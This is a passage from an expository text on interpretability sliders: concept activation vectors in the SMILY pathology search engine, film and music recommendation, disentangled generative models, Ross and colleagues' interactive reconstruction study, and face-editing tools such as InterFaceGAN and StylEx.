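Cai and colleagues switched to relative CAVs because the low end of the "Fused Glands" slider sometimes returned tissue with no glands, where users expected separate ones. In a simplified embedding with two numbers, the first measures how much gland tissue an image contains and the second how fused the glands are. Fused glands are at $(1, 1)$, separate glands at $(1, 0)$ and tissue without glands at $(0, 0)$. If most of the random negative images have no glands, the original CAV points roughly from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, so moving back along it from fused glands leads to tissue without glands. A relative CAV trained on fused and separate glands points from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, so moving back along it leads to separate glands.

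The relative CAV also has a limitation when the query has no glands. Moving the slider up then leads to $(0, 1)$, which would mean fusion in an image with no glands. The real images nearest to that point might show almost anything. A relative CAV suits a pathologist comparing two kinds of gland, while an ordinary CAV is better for adding glands to a search that has none.

High slider settings can also retrieve images of the wrong concept. At the maximum setting, "Fused Glands" returned some images of benign stroma, which contains small dots that resemble extremely fused glands. Participants found this jarring because the two have opposite medical meanings. In the earlier test, a pathologist guessed the concept from the images alone and named three extra concepts for "Fused Glands". Two of these were biologically related to it, and the pathologist found them less surprising. Cai and colleagues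 suggest adding look-alikes such as benign stroma to the negative examples so that the CAV separates them from the target.

### Testing the search engine

Although the designers had not planned for it, participants also used the tools to work out what had caused results that looked wrong. Some guessed that the algorithm was responding to a particular nucleus or to a large benign gland at the edge of the image, then cropped out that feature and searched again. If the odd results disappeared, the feature had probably caused them.

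Such tests also helped participants decide whether the mistake was their own. One participant's searches kept returning images of prostatic intraepithelial neoplasia, a growth of abnormal cells inside the glands, and the participant remarked, "Now I'm questioning myself". An unexpected result may be noise, or it may show something the pathologist has missed. Removing a suspected cause and repeating the search is a reasonable way to check which, although Cai and colleagues did not measure how often participants reached the right conclusion.

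These experiments show how the embedding arranges images. SMILY has no diagnostic classifier, so they can't show what one relies on. Its network learned to group everyday photographs, and the diagnoses on the screen are those of past patients. If moving "Fused Glands" to the right replaces grade 3 cases with grade 4 cases, the pathologist learns that images further along this direction tend to come from patients with grade 4 cancer. The slider would behave the same way whether a separate network that predicts Gleason grades gave fused glands a large weight or none. To investigate that network, an analyst would need to compute TCAV scores on its activations or, better, change the gland fusion in its input images.

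The same distinction matters for the diagnosis. Some participants felt more certain when successive refinements returned more cases in the category they had in mind. Suppose that 6 of the first 15 results are grade 4, and that this rises to 12 of 15 after the pathologist moves the slider towards fused glands. Fused glands are a sign of grade 4, so moving the slider towards them would raise the number for almost any query, including one from a patient with grade 3 cancer. The increase is therefore not evidence for grade 4, since only the original 6 of 15 reflects the patient's unaltered tissue.

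Cai and colleagues recognise that this risks confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits an existing belief. They found no sign that SMILY made decisions worse, but a study of this size could easily have missed such an effect. They suggest that such systems could highlight refinements the user has not tried, or alert the user when evidence builds up for a different diagnosis. A pathologist can reduce the risk by moving the slider both ways and comparing the patient's tissue with the results at each setting, instead of counting diagnoses at one end.

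### Concepts in film, image and music search

Participants in the SMILY study could not add their own concepts. Mood Board Search, which Google released in 2022 for artists and photographers, lets users do this (Kim and Lentz, 2022, *Enabling Creative Expression with Concept Activation Vectors*). A user collects a few images that share a mood or visual quality. The tool trains a CAV on them and searches a collection for the images that match it best. It also divides each image in the collection in 15 different ways to find matching details. The user can give some images more weight or add images that show the opposite.

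Mood Board Search has no query image and is designed to rank images by the CAV alone. SMILY's slider approaches this ranking at very high settings. Kim and Lentz report that mismatches between the model's version of a concept and the user's often inspired their collaborators, though a pathologist would be unlikely to welcome them.

Film recommendation is closer to SMILY, because a request such as "less violent" should leave the viewer's other tastes alone. Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, start with a model that represents each viewer and each film by an embedding and predicts a rating from their dot product. They train CAVs for tags such as "funny" on the films to which viewers have given the tag. When a viewer asks for something funnier, the system adds a multiple of the CAV to the viewer's embedding:

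$$\phi_U(u) \leftarrow \phi_U(u) + \alpha\,\phi_g.$$

Here $\phi_U(u)$ is the embedding of viewer $u$, $\phi_g$ is the CAV for tag $g$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The step changes each film's score by $\alpha$ times the dot product of the CAV and the film's embedding. If the viewer is at $(1, 0)$, the CAV is $(0, 1)$, and the films are at the positions of images A, B and C above, the top film is A with no step, B with a step of 0.5, and C with a step of 2. The step can therefore overshoot here too, and Göpfert and colleagues tune its size to give the best recommendations.

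SMILY can search for a moderate amount of a concept because it looks for images near a point, which can lie in the middle of a range. The other system uses a dot product, which keeps rising along the CAV, so it can represent a viewer who likes or dislikes violence but not one who prefers somewhat violent films. To allow for such tastes, Göpfert and colleagues also trained CAVs in the hidden layers of a neural network, which gave slightly better results on real film tags.

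They also account for people using the same word to mean different things, which SMILY does not address. For example, one viewer might use "funny" for slapstick and another for dry satire. Their method groups viewers by how they use a tag and trains a CAV for each group. To test it, they merged the tags "parody", "satire" and "dark humor" into one artificial tag. Using several CAVs instead of one raised the share of film pairs ordered correctly from 0.705 to 0.874.

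Part of such a gain can come from overfitting. Another artificial tag marked whether a film came out in an odd-numbered year, which should have nothing to do with taste. A single CAV ordered 50.5% of the pairs correctly, close to chance, but the method with several CAVs reached 59.3%. Göpfert and colleagues also compared their CAVs with the judgments of 100 people, and the rank correlation rose from 0.199 to 0.388 when each tag could have several meanings. However, they assigned each person to the meaning that best fitted their own answers, which favours the more flexible method.

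The failure of the odd-year tag supports the hypothesis that a model trained only on ratings learns the attributes that matter to viewers, although one irrelevant tag is a small test. If the hypothesis is right, finding a good CAV in such a model is some evidence that the attribute is relevant to taste. Finding one in SMILY's embedding is not similar evidence that an attribute is relevant to diagnosis, because SMILY's training had nothing to do with disease.

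Göpfert and colleagues tested the requests for "more" or "less" of an attribute only on simulated viewers. Recommendations improved over successive requests. But in the simulation based on real film ratings, each viewer's understanding of a tag was identical to the system's CAV, while real viewers would sometimes mean something different by the tag.

More recent systems often replace CAVs with features from sparse autoencoders, which are learned without examples of a named concept. *Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery* (Guinot, Riou and colleagues, 2026) lets a listener start from a track and type a request for more piano or no guitar. The method finds a small set of audio features that together reproduce the embedding of the typed word, strengthens or weakens them in the track's embedding, and searches again from the modified embedding. Finding the features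 takes about 20 milliseconds, which is fast enough for interactive use.

For every edit, Guinot and colleagues measured how much the target concept changed and how much unrelated tags changed, a check that SMILY's blinded test lacked. Stronger edits increased both changes. For the same amount of unwanted change, their method altered the target more than a simpler method that picked the features most similar to the typed word. The simpler method did worse because those features were often inactive in music that had the quality. The measurements came from tags and automatic classifiers, so they don't show whether listeners would notice the improvement.

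Similar controls now exist for text and films. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removes an unwanted concept from a text search by setting its features to zero. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) strengthens a feature linked to the director David Lynch, which moves viewers' embeddings more towards *Blue Velvet* and *Mulholland Drive* than towards *Eraserhead*. The paper treats this difference as a sign of personalisation. But many viewers' embeddings converge on the same two films, which would also be expected if turning up the control overrode individual tastes.

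### Pathology search in 2026

Roesel, Kiermeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors*, used networks trained on tissue images to build a search engine for a hospital department's archive of 137 cases, covering 12 types of tumour. They compared four networks, the largest of which was trained on 5.5 million slides. When a pathologist chose the region to search, the largest network's first result had the correct diagnosis 62.5% of the time, and at least one of its top five did 81.3% of the time. These averages give every tumour type equal weight.

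The system resembles SMILY with only the region tool. A pathologist selects part of a slide, gets a ranked list of past cases with their diagnoses, and can inspect the patches responsible for each match. It has no slider for a concept such as gland fusion. SMILY participants found regions with several patterns tiring to analyse. For such regions, Roesel and colleagues' engine groups similar patches and searches for each group separately.

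All their slides came from the same model of scanner, which makes the search easier. Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity*, tested what happens when a correct match looks different for technical reasons. They gave each model a reference patch and two candidates. One candidate showed the same kind of tissue from another slide or institution, and the other showed different tissue from the same source as the reference. A model choosing at random would be right half the time.

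The specialised pathology networks often did worse than that. On one set of breast cancer slides, the five networks picked the correct patch in 19 to 23% of comparisons between slides. General-purpose language models that accept images did better, at 35 to 46%, but were still below chance. On a set of colorectal slides, the specialised networks scored 55 to 72% and the language models 64 to 75%.

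Hegde and colleagues expected SMILY's network to work well across laboratories because it had not learned the characteristics of any one scanner. Newer results from Zhang and colleagues give reason to doubt this. They tested ResNet-50, a general image network, and it was right in only 30% of the comparisons on the breast cancer slides. They did not test SMILY's own network, but a network trained on everyday photographs can evidently still match images by colour and texture instead of disease.

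A concept slider doesn't solve this problem. If staining separates two laboratories' images by a large distance, a query from one laboratory may never reach the relevant cases from the other, however far the pathologist moves "Fused Glands". SMILY also has sliders for processing artifacts, such as overstaining, but moving one shifts the query towards a different appearance and doesn't make the search ignore staining. To do that, a designer would have to remove the staining direction from the query and every stored embedding. Even this might not be enough, because slides from different institutions also differ in tissue thickness, cutting angle and scanner optics, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

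## Sliders over dimensions a generative model learned for itself

The name of SMILY's "Fused Glands" slider tells a pathologist what it should do, but a generative model's latent dimensions have no names, so users have to work out what each slider means from how the images change. Ross and colleagues tested whether people can learn to steer a model with such sliders, since if they can, the dimensions probably make sense to them.

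### From a few numbers to a picture

The decoder is the part of a generative model that turns latent numbers into an instance. One decoder in the study takes five numbers and returns a black-and-white image of 4,096 pixels. Running the decoder again with one number changed and the other four fixed shows what that dimension does.

An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses each image, and a decoder, which rebuilds it. The two are trained together until the rebuilt images resemble the originals. Many different encodings meet this goal equally well.

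Suppose the images differ only in the size $s$ and the position $p$ of a shape, and that both vary independently along a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. One model might store $s$ and $p$ themselves. Another might store

$$u = \frac{s + p}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{s - p}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The second decoder can recover $s$ and $p$ from $u$ and $v$, so it produces the same pictures. Since $u$ and $v$ are also independent and follow the same bell curve, both models fit the training images equally well. The first model is disentangled, because each slider controls one property. In the second, moving the slider for $u$ by one unit changes both size and position by 0.71.

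In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this result. For any model with independent latent dimensions, infinitely many others generate the same data while mixing all of its dimensions together. A training method can still favour readable dimensions through its built-in assumptions, but the data alone cannot distinguish between these models. They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they could not reliably identify the well-disentangled models without labels for the true factors.

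### Penalties that encourage separate dimensions

A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each image as a small cloud of possible latent values instead of a single point. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VAE}}(x) = \mathbb{E}[\text{reconstruction error}] + \mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{enc}(x) \,\|\, p(z)),$$

where $\mathrm{enc}(x)$ is the cloud for image $x$, $p(z)$ is a standard bell-shaped distribution with independent dimensions, and KL measures how far the first distribution departs from the second. Many researchers expect this penalty to make the dimensions easier to interpret.

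A later variant, the β-TCVAE, adds a penalty on total correlation, which measures how strongly the latent dimensions depend on each other:

$$\mathrm{TC}(q(z)) = \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z) \,\Big\|\, \prod_j q(z_j)\Big).$$

Here $q(z)$ is the joint distribution of the latent values and $q(z_j)$ is the distribution of dimension $j$ alone. The total correlation is zero if the dimensions are independent. For two normally distributed dimensions with a correlation of 0.8, it is about 0.51.

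The penalty is the same for $(s, p)$ and $(u, v)$, because both pairs have a total correlation of zero. *Where and What?* (2021) shows the same problem with generated images. Rotating the axes of a disentangled space left the dimensions independent, but each one then changed several visible properties. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), which introduced the β-TCVAE, acknowledges that earlier work offered no strong evidence linking independence to disentanglement, but reports a strong relation in its own models.

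Researchers usually measure disentanglement by comparing each dimension with the factors that generated the data, which requires a dataset where those factors are known. Even then, a high score can be misleading. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) describes a model that did not capture the orientation of shapes but still got a perfect score on an earlier measure. In *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021), models scored almost perfectly even though usually only two of five dimensions looked well learned.

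### Traversals, exemplars and live sliders

Papers on generative models usually show a dimension through a fixed traversal, a row of pictures in which one latent number rises in equal steps while the others stay the same. *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025), for example, varies single dimensions from −1 to 1 for images from a robot's camera and concludes that one dimension seems to match one factor. But a row shows the effect on only one starting image, and a dimension that thickens the stroke of a 1 might turn a 3 into an 8. *Disentangling by Factorising* considers such inspection too subjective and slow for comparing methods, since a fair comparison would need many images and training runs.

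Static exemplars are groups of instances with low, medium and high values of one dimension. The other dimensions vary freely within each group, so viewers have to spot what its instances have in common. With live sliders, they can set the other dimensions first, then move one and watch the change. This lets them test a guess on many different instances and see how dimensions interact.

### The reconstruction task

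Each question in Ross and colleagues' task follows the same procedure:

1. The program draws two sets of latent values, $z$ and $z'$, and decodes them into a starting instance $x = g(z)$ and a target $x' = g(z')$.
2. The participant sees both instances, one control for each latent dimension, and a percentage that shows how closely the instances agree.
3. The participant moves the controls until the distance $d(x, x')$ is no greater than a threshold $\epsilon$.
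4. Anyone who has tried for a set time without success may skip the question.

The same decoder produced the target picture, so some slider settings always reproduce it exactly. A person who fails to match it has not found those settings.

The researchers used three datasets. The images in dSprites show simple shapes that vary in type, size, rotation and horizontal and vertical position. Sinelines contains curves of 64 points, each the sum of a straight line and a wave:

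$$x_t = z_1 t + z_2 + z_3 \sin(z_4 t + z_5).$$

The five factors are slope, height, amplitude, frequency and phase. The third dataset, MNIST, contains handwritten digits, and nobody knows a full set of true factors for them.

For Sinelines, the distance was the share of points at which the curves differed by more than 0.5. For dSprites, it was the total difference in pixel values divided by the total brightness of both images. Participants had to reach 90% agreement on both. For digits, they needed 75%, measured as the number of pixels that were white in both images divided by the number that were white in either. Participants could skip after 30 seconds of activity on the first two datasets and 45 seconds on digits.

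The main measure was the completion rate, the share of questions that a person solved. The program also recorded the time per question, the total distance the sliders travelled and the error accumulated over time. The accumulated error is high for someone who spends a long time far from the target. After using each model, participants rated its difficulty from 1 to 7.

### Results on shapes and curves

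In their first large study, Ross and colleagues recruited crowd workers and analysed results from 90 of them. Each person worked with one dataset and did one of three tasks. Interactive reconstruction was done by 15 people on dSprites and 15 on Sinelines, while the other 60 did baseline tasks with static pictures. Everyone used three models: a plain autoencoder, a VAE and a ground-truth model whose dimensions were the true factors.

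| Dataset | Model | Disentanglement score | Completion rate | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Ground truth | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.2 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.51 | 6.2 |
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.15 | 6.9 |
| Sinelines | Ground truth | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.0 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.63 | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.34 | 5.9 |

The researchers ran 435 statistical tests across their experiments, so they required a p-value below 0.00011. The difference in completion between the ground-truth model and the autoencoder met this threshold on both datasets, but the differences between the VAE and the other two models did not. Time was a less consistent measure. On Sinelines, people took an average of 53 seconds per question with the VAE, 70 with the ground-truth model and 99 with the autoencoder.

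A pilot study in which three graduate students thought aloud suggests why completion rates differed. One student named all five dimensions of the dSprites ground-truth model during the first question but could not tell what the autoencoder's sliders did. With the VAE, the same student found that two sliders moved the shape diagonally, much like $u$ and $v$ in the example above. Another student quickly found the VAE's sliders for slope and height on Sinelines but struggled with the wave.

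### When static exemplars favoured the entangled model

In the baseline tasks, participants saw an instance and guessed whether one hidden dimension was low, medium or high. One group could look at traversals, and another could look at exemplars, with eight for each level and a button for more. If this task measured understanding, people should have done best with the ground-truth model.

On Sinelines, participants with exemplars answered 81% of the questions correctly for the autoencoder and 65% for the ground-truth model. They also rated the autoencoder as less difficult, at 4.5 compared with 5.3. Yet they agreed equally with the statement that a control made sense, giving both models an average of 3.7 out of 5. On dSprites, participants did better with the ground-truth model, as expected, answering 75% correctly compared with 61% for the autoencoder.

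The Sinelines difference had a p-value of 0.003, which misses the corrected threshold, so the study does not establish that people generally do better with entangled models. It does show that the exemplar task failed to identify the model with the readable dimensions, in large part because the autoencoder's high and low exemplars often showed little variety, so a participant could choose the group that looked most like the given curve. The pilot participants described matching this way, and one called it "blind trust".

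The ground-truth model was hard for the opposite reason. A person could understand phase and frequency perfectly and still get questions about them wrong. A wave's phase runs in a circle from 0 to $2\pi$. The task took low phase values from around the 3rd percentile and high ones from around the 97th, which are only 6% of a cycle apart, so the two groups look almost the same. Changing the frequency also has almost no visible effect when the amplitude is small.

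How well people sort exemplars is therefore weak evidence of whether they understand a dimension. This matters for any tool that explains a direction through example pictures, including SMILY. But the comparison does not show that live control made the reconstruction task better, because Ross and colleagues deliberately gave the baseline several other weaknesses. It showed dimensions one at a time, separated the pictures from the question and gave feedback only after each answer. To isolate the effect of live control, a study could let one group explore with sliders and another with exemplars, then give both the same quiz.

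### Results on handwritten digits

The second large study analysed data from 105 crowd workers, 15 for each of seven models. Besides autoencoders and a VAE, it included a β-TCVAE and InfoGAN, a different kind of generative model that tries to separate a digit's identity from its style. It also included a semi-supervised β-TCVAE, which received the correct digit as an extra input during training. Participants using this model had a row of unlabelled buttons for the digit as well as sliders for style.

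| Model | Sliders or other controls | Completion rate | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.38 | 5.6 |
| VAE | 5 | 0.40 | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | 5 | 0.51 | 5.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 0.61 | 5.0 |
| Semi-supervised | 5, plus digit buttons | 0.72 | 3.4 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 0.35 | 5.3 |
| Semi-supervised | 10, plus digit buttons | 0.71 | 4.4 |

The difference between the semi-supervised model's value of 0.72 and the autoencoder's 0.38 has a p-value of 0.0006, which again did not meet the corrected threshold. The difference in accumulated error did meet it.

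The most successful model was the only one with a control whose meaning people had set with labels, so the study is better evidence for supplying a meaningful dimension than for discovering one automatically. Among the models trained without labels, the β-TCVAE did best, but the evidence for its lead over the autoencoder is modest, with a p-value of about 0.02 calculated from the published averages and spreads. The VAE did hardly better than the autoencoder. *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) found a positive relation between disentanglement and interpretability, but it measured interpretability with feature attribution methods rather than by testing people.

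Ten students also worked on the digits while thinking aloud, five with the five-slider models and five with the ten-slider models. All ten found the semi-supervised model more comprehensible than the autoencoder. With five sliders, students' agreement that they understood the model's dimensions was 3.6 out of 5 for the semi-supervised model and 1.4 for the autoencoder. With ten sliders, the semi-supervised model's rating fell to 2.4, even though its completion rate barely changed.

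The names that students typed beside the sliders support these ratings. Students independently gave one semi-supervised slider labels such as "Rotation", "rotate" and "LR Skew". Labels for the β-TCVAE sliders were often sequences such as "3-5-6", which suggests that the slider changed the digit itself. On average, only one in five students could name a given dimension of the five-slider autoencoder.

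### Objections to the test

The researchers recruited 156 people for the digits experiment and kept 105. They excluded anyone who solved none of the seven questions, partly to remove people who gave up and partly because some never noticed the digit buttons. They kept 88% of participants for the larger semi-supervised model but only 42% for the larger autoencoder. If everyone excluded had tried and still solved nothing, including them would lower the autoencoder's completion rate from 0.35 to about 0.15 and the semi-supervised model's from 0.71 to about 0.62. The exclusions may therefore have made the hardest model look better than it was. But removing people who overlooked the buttons favours the models that had them.

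Pixel agreement is also a poor measure of how similar two images look. If a vertical stroke is two pixels wide and its copy lies one pixel to the right, the two share only a third of their combined area. If the copy lies two pixels to the right, they share none, though the pictures look almost the same. Eight of the ten students complained that the percentage did not match their impression. Ross and colleagues reply that people rarely reached the threshold without finding the images similar, and they suggest that future studies use measures designed to reflect human perception.

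The models had at most ten continuous dimensions, far fewer than many generative models have. For models with more dimensions, the researchers propose letting people group the controls or work on a few at a time. They also suspect that a model with 100 interacting dimensions may be beyond human understanding.

People might also succeed by trial and error, without understanding the sliders. When a model confused them, several students stopped looking for meanings and moved one slider until the agreement stopped rising, then tried another. One remarked that this left enough attention to hold a conversation. Ross and colleagues argue that having fewer pictures to search through doesn't explain why people did better with some models, because the semi-supervised model could reproduce a wider range of digits than the β-TCVAE and still had a higher completion rate. People also improved most consistently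 with the ground-truth and semi-supervised models, as one would expect if they were learning what the sliders meant.

This reply addresses how large the search is, but not whether someone can reach the target by adjusting one slider at a time. In the size and position example, suppose the screen shows the sum of the two errors. With the disentangled model, someone who knows nothing about the sliders can move each one until the error stops falling and reach the target in one pass. With the entangled model, the displayed error equals $\sqrt{2}$ times the larger of the two sliders' errors. If $u$ is 3 units from its target and $v$ is 2, moving $u$ helps only until it is also 2 units away. After that, moving either slider alone cannot reduce the error, even though both are still 2 units from their targets.

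A disentangled model can therefore have a higher completion rate even if nobody understands it. The matching labels and the students' comments are better evidence of understanding than the completion rate alone. Researchers could estimate how much blind search contributes by comparing people's success with that of a program that only follows the agreement percentage.

### Later uses of the task

In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) asked 138 people to recreate faces from the image generator StyleGAN2 using between one and ten sliders. Each slider controlled a main direction of variation, found with principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. Participants decided for themselves when a face was close enough. The researchers had removed an agreement percentage from the interface because some people had relied on it instead of paying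 attention to the sliders.

Each additional slider increased the number of actions by an estimated 19% and made the result less accurate. People also found individual sliders harder to interpret when there were more of them. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five at once. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) points out that PCA often finds mixed dimensions, so this limit is probably too strict for clear ones.

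In half of the tasks, five preview images appeared along each slider. With plain sliders, people usually tried the controls from top to bottom and at first moved away from the target. With previews, they made fewer moves and chose sliders more selectively, but were not significantly faster or more accurate. Time and accuracy alone would not have shown this change in strategy. Even with previews, many people wanted labels.

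*LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the global directions with local ones. The user chooses a neighbourhood of similar images, then adjusts the image along directions calculated for that neighbourhood. Fifteen students recreated six pictures of wild animals with this tool and with the GANSlider interface. They achieved similar accuracy with both, but needed more actions and more time with the new tool. They found the neighbourhoods easier for getting started and the sliders easier for fine adjustments, though the meaning of the controls remained somewhat unclear in both interfaces.

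Li and colleagues measured distance in one of StyleGAN2's internal spaces instead of comparing pixels. In several cases, the picture that looked closer to the target had the larger measured distance. The researchers judged this by eye, but the result suggests that replacing pixels with a network's internal numbers does not automatically solve the problem that Ross's students noticed.

Both studies compared interfaces for a single generator, so they don't test the original claim that the task can rank models by how understandable they are. Dang and colleagues suggest varying both the interface and the degree of disentanglement in the same experiment, which would show whether a more disentangled model still has an advantage when every slider has previews.

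In *Interactive Visual Exploration of Latent Spaces for Explainable AI* (2025), Metta, Cappuccio and Rinzivillo proposed a very similar "Identikit Game", in which a player turns one image into another by choosing from grids of previews. They want to use players' success to decide how many latent dimensions a model should have, and they applied the interface to medical images as well as digits. They were still planning their studies with doctors and other users. *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024) includes interactive reconstruction among methods for healthcare, although the original experiments with it involved only shapes, curves and digits.

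Searching for a target design does not always require sliders. In *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs* (2026), 40 people searched for target wheels by repeatedly choosing the best of four suggestions. They never had to know what a dimension did, so their success depended on the latent space and the suggestions.

Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026), in *From Embeddings to Exploration*, compared live exploration with a static display more directly. Sixteen computer scientists examined a classifier with a fixed map of existing images and with a VAE that generated new images between them. The live version helped them reason about what would change a prediction, while the fixed map sometimes showed the boundaries between classes more clearly. The two versions also arranged the images differently, so live control alone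 may not explain these results.

Newer image generators have revived interest in automatically discovered sliders. *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) generates thousands of images from one prompt, finds their main directions of variation in CLIP's embedding space, and trains a slider for each. A language model then names each slider from pairs of images. *ELROND* (2026) objects that these directions reflect how CLIP organises images, which may differ from how the generator does.

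In Gandikota and colleagues' user study, participants judged the resulting images more diverse than the unmodified generator's in 72% of comparisons and more useful in 66%. These ratings are of the images, not the controls. Researchers could test whether a name added afterwards helps people predict what a slider will do by giving two groups a reconstruction task and showing the names to only one.

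## How the kinds of slider differ, and systems that combine them

The sliders in SMILY and interactive reconstruction look alike on a screen, but Ross and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that SMILY's control predefined meaningful features, while those in interactive reconstruction control dimensions that a generative model has learned on its own. As far as they knew, no one in human-computer interaction had studied people adjusting such learned dimensions, least of all to measure how interpretable a model is. Their claim is only about user research, since they cite an earlier interface that had such sliders.

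They also wanted their task to present "the whole truth" about a model. They cite a study by Kulesza and others in which people understood a model more accurately when given a complete explanation, even though it was much more complex. Five controls are enough to produce everything that a generative model with five latent dimensions can draw, but a handful of named concepts can't cover an image classifier as completely.

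The table compares the systems on this point and several others. The last column refers to the sliders in interactive reconstruction.

| | Prospector and the What-If Tool | TCAV | SMILY's concept sliders | Generative sliders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who fixes the meaning? | Whoever defined the data's columns | The analyst who collects the concept examples | The designers and pathologists who choose and label concepts | Nobody; users work it out |
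| What changes? | The input | One layer's activations, by a tiny step | The search query | The latent numbers |
| What does the user see? | A new score, or in the What-If Tool also a real record | One score for a whole class | Real past cases with diagnoses | A synthetic instance |
| Do the controls cover the whole model? | Yes, if every column has one | No, only the concepts tested | No, only the concepts with sliders | Yes |
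| What does it reveal about a classifier's decision? | The exact output for the altered record | How often a small step raises the logit | Nothing, as SMILY has no diagnostic classifier | Nothing, unless a classifier scores the instances |
| How does it fail away from the data? | It scores records that could not exist | The step may lead to activations that no real picture produces | It returns a real case that matches poorly | It draws a distorted or implausible instance |

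### Names and displays

In the table, all the unnamed controls produce synthetic instances, and all the sliders that retrieve real images have names, but other combinations are possible. A direction in a space of activations or latent numbers is a list of numbers, which people can name before they use it, afterwards or never. Once a slider has moved a point along that direction, a program can look up the nearest stored instance or generate a new one.

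Some methods extract concepts from a classifier without labels and illustrate each one with patches of real images. *Explaining in Style* (2021) describes these methods and points out that patches are poor at conveying attributes without a fixed location, such as size. Image editors instead pair named concepts with synthetic images. For example, a slider called "age" changes a synthetic face.

Whether sliders are named in advance affects which questions a user can ask. Named sliders cover only the concepts somebody thought to include, while an unnamed slider may reveal something unexpected but leaves the user to interpret it. Whether a slider shows real or synthetic images affects what the user can conclude. A retrieved tissue image comes with a patient's diagnosis, which a synthetic image can't have. But two real cases always differ in many ways, while a good generator can change only the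 glands.

Whether a system explains a classifier depends on whether a classifier scores the instances, not on either choice. A classifier does score them in some of the systems below.

### Named directions in a face generator

In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) used almost the same method as for a CAV, but in the latent space of an image generator. Their generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real photographs. Each generator turns 512 latent numbers into a face.

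The researchers generated 500,000 faces from random latent numbers. A separate network, trained on labelled photographs, scored every face for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and trained a linear classifier on 70% of them to separate the two groups by their latent numbers. The normal $n$ to its boundary became the slider's direction:

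$$z_{\text{edit}} = z + \alpha n.$$

The formula is the same as for SMILY's sliders, but here the generator draws a face at the new point. For the GAN PGGAN, the boundaries correctly classified over 95% of the remaining clear cases and over 75% of the other 480,000 faces, many of them ambiguous. Moving along a direction changed a face gradually, although the classifier had learned from only two groups.

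The sliders also inherited correlations from the training photographs, in which older people were more often men and more often wore glasses. In PGGAN, making a face older tended to make it more masculine. Shen and colleagues corrected this by removing the part of the age direction that lay along the gender direction:

$$n_{\text{new}} = n_{\text{age}} - (n_{\text{age}} \cdot n_{\text{gender}})\, n_{\text{gender}}.$$

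If the age direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the gender direction is $(1, 0)$, the new direction is $(0, 0.8)$, and moving along it leaves the first number unchanged. A step of length one along the new direction raises the age score only 0.8 times as much as the same step along the original age direction, so the same change in age requires a move 1.25 times as long. Long moves are risky because faces far from the boundary no longer look like the same person.

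Perpendicular directions do not guarantee separate controls either. StyleGAN, a newer generator, has a second latent space in which the directions for different attributes were already almost perpendicular, so the correction had little to remove, yet ageing a face could still add glasses. Cosine similarities between directions would not reveal this, so an analyst also has to look at the edited faces.

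### Generators trained with a classifier

Feeding a classifier faces edited with an age slider can help show how age affects its output, but this approach only tests attributes that someone has thought to name. *Explaining in Style* presents StylEx, which searches for the attributes that affect a particular classifier's output and leaves people to name them.

StylEx trains a StyleGAN2 generator together with an encoder, so that it can rebuild real images from latent numbers. The generator also receives the classifier's output for the original image, and training penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs for the original $x$ and the rebuilt image $x'$:

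$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(C(x') \,\|\, C(x)\big).$$

Without this penalty, a generator can produce convincing pictures that lack the small details a classifier depends on.

A procedure called AttFind then searches for useful controls among the generator's style coordinates, the numbers that set an image's appearance layer by layer. To explain the class "dog", for example, it takes images that the classifier does not label "dog". It moves each coordinate up and down in every image, records the change in the "dog" logit, and selects the coordinate with the largest average effect. It then sets aside the images on which this coordinate had a large effect and repeats the search on the rest. AttFind discards coordinates that raise the logit whichever way they move.

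To measure how much the selected coordinates matter, the researchers changed up to ten of them in each of 1,000 images and counted how often the classifier's label flipped. For photographs of the retina, training the generator with the classifier raised the rate from 0% to 100%. Without the classifier, the generator had produced only healthy retinas. The rate rose from 58% to 91% for healthy and diseased leaves, but only from 16% to 25% for cats and dogs. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that the researchers had to change 40 coordinates to flip the label on 94% of the images. For faces, training with the classifier made almost no difference.

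People could usually recognise the attributes. Participants who were shown two animations of one attribute identified another animation of it 92 to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier; chance was 50%. With an earlier method of selecting style coordinates, the figure was 65 to 91%. Every participant used the word "glasses" when asked to describe the top attribute for a classifier of perceived age.

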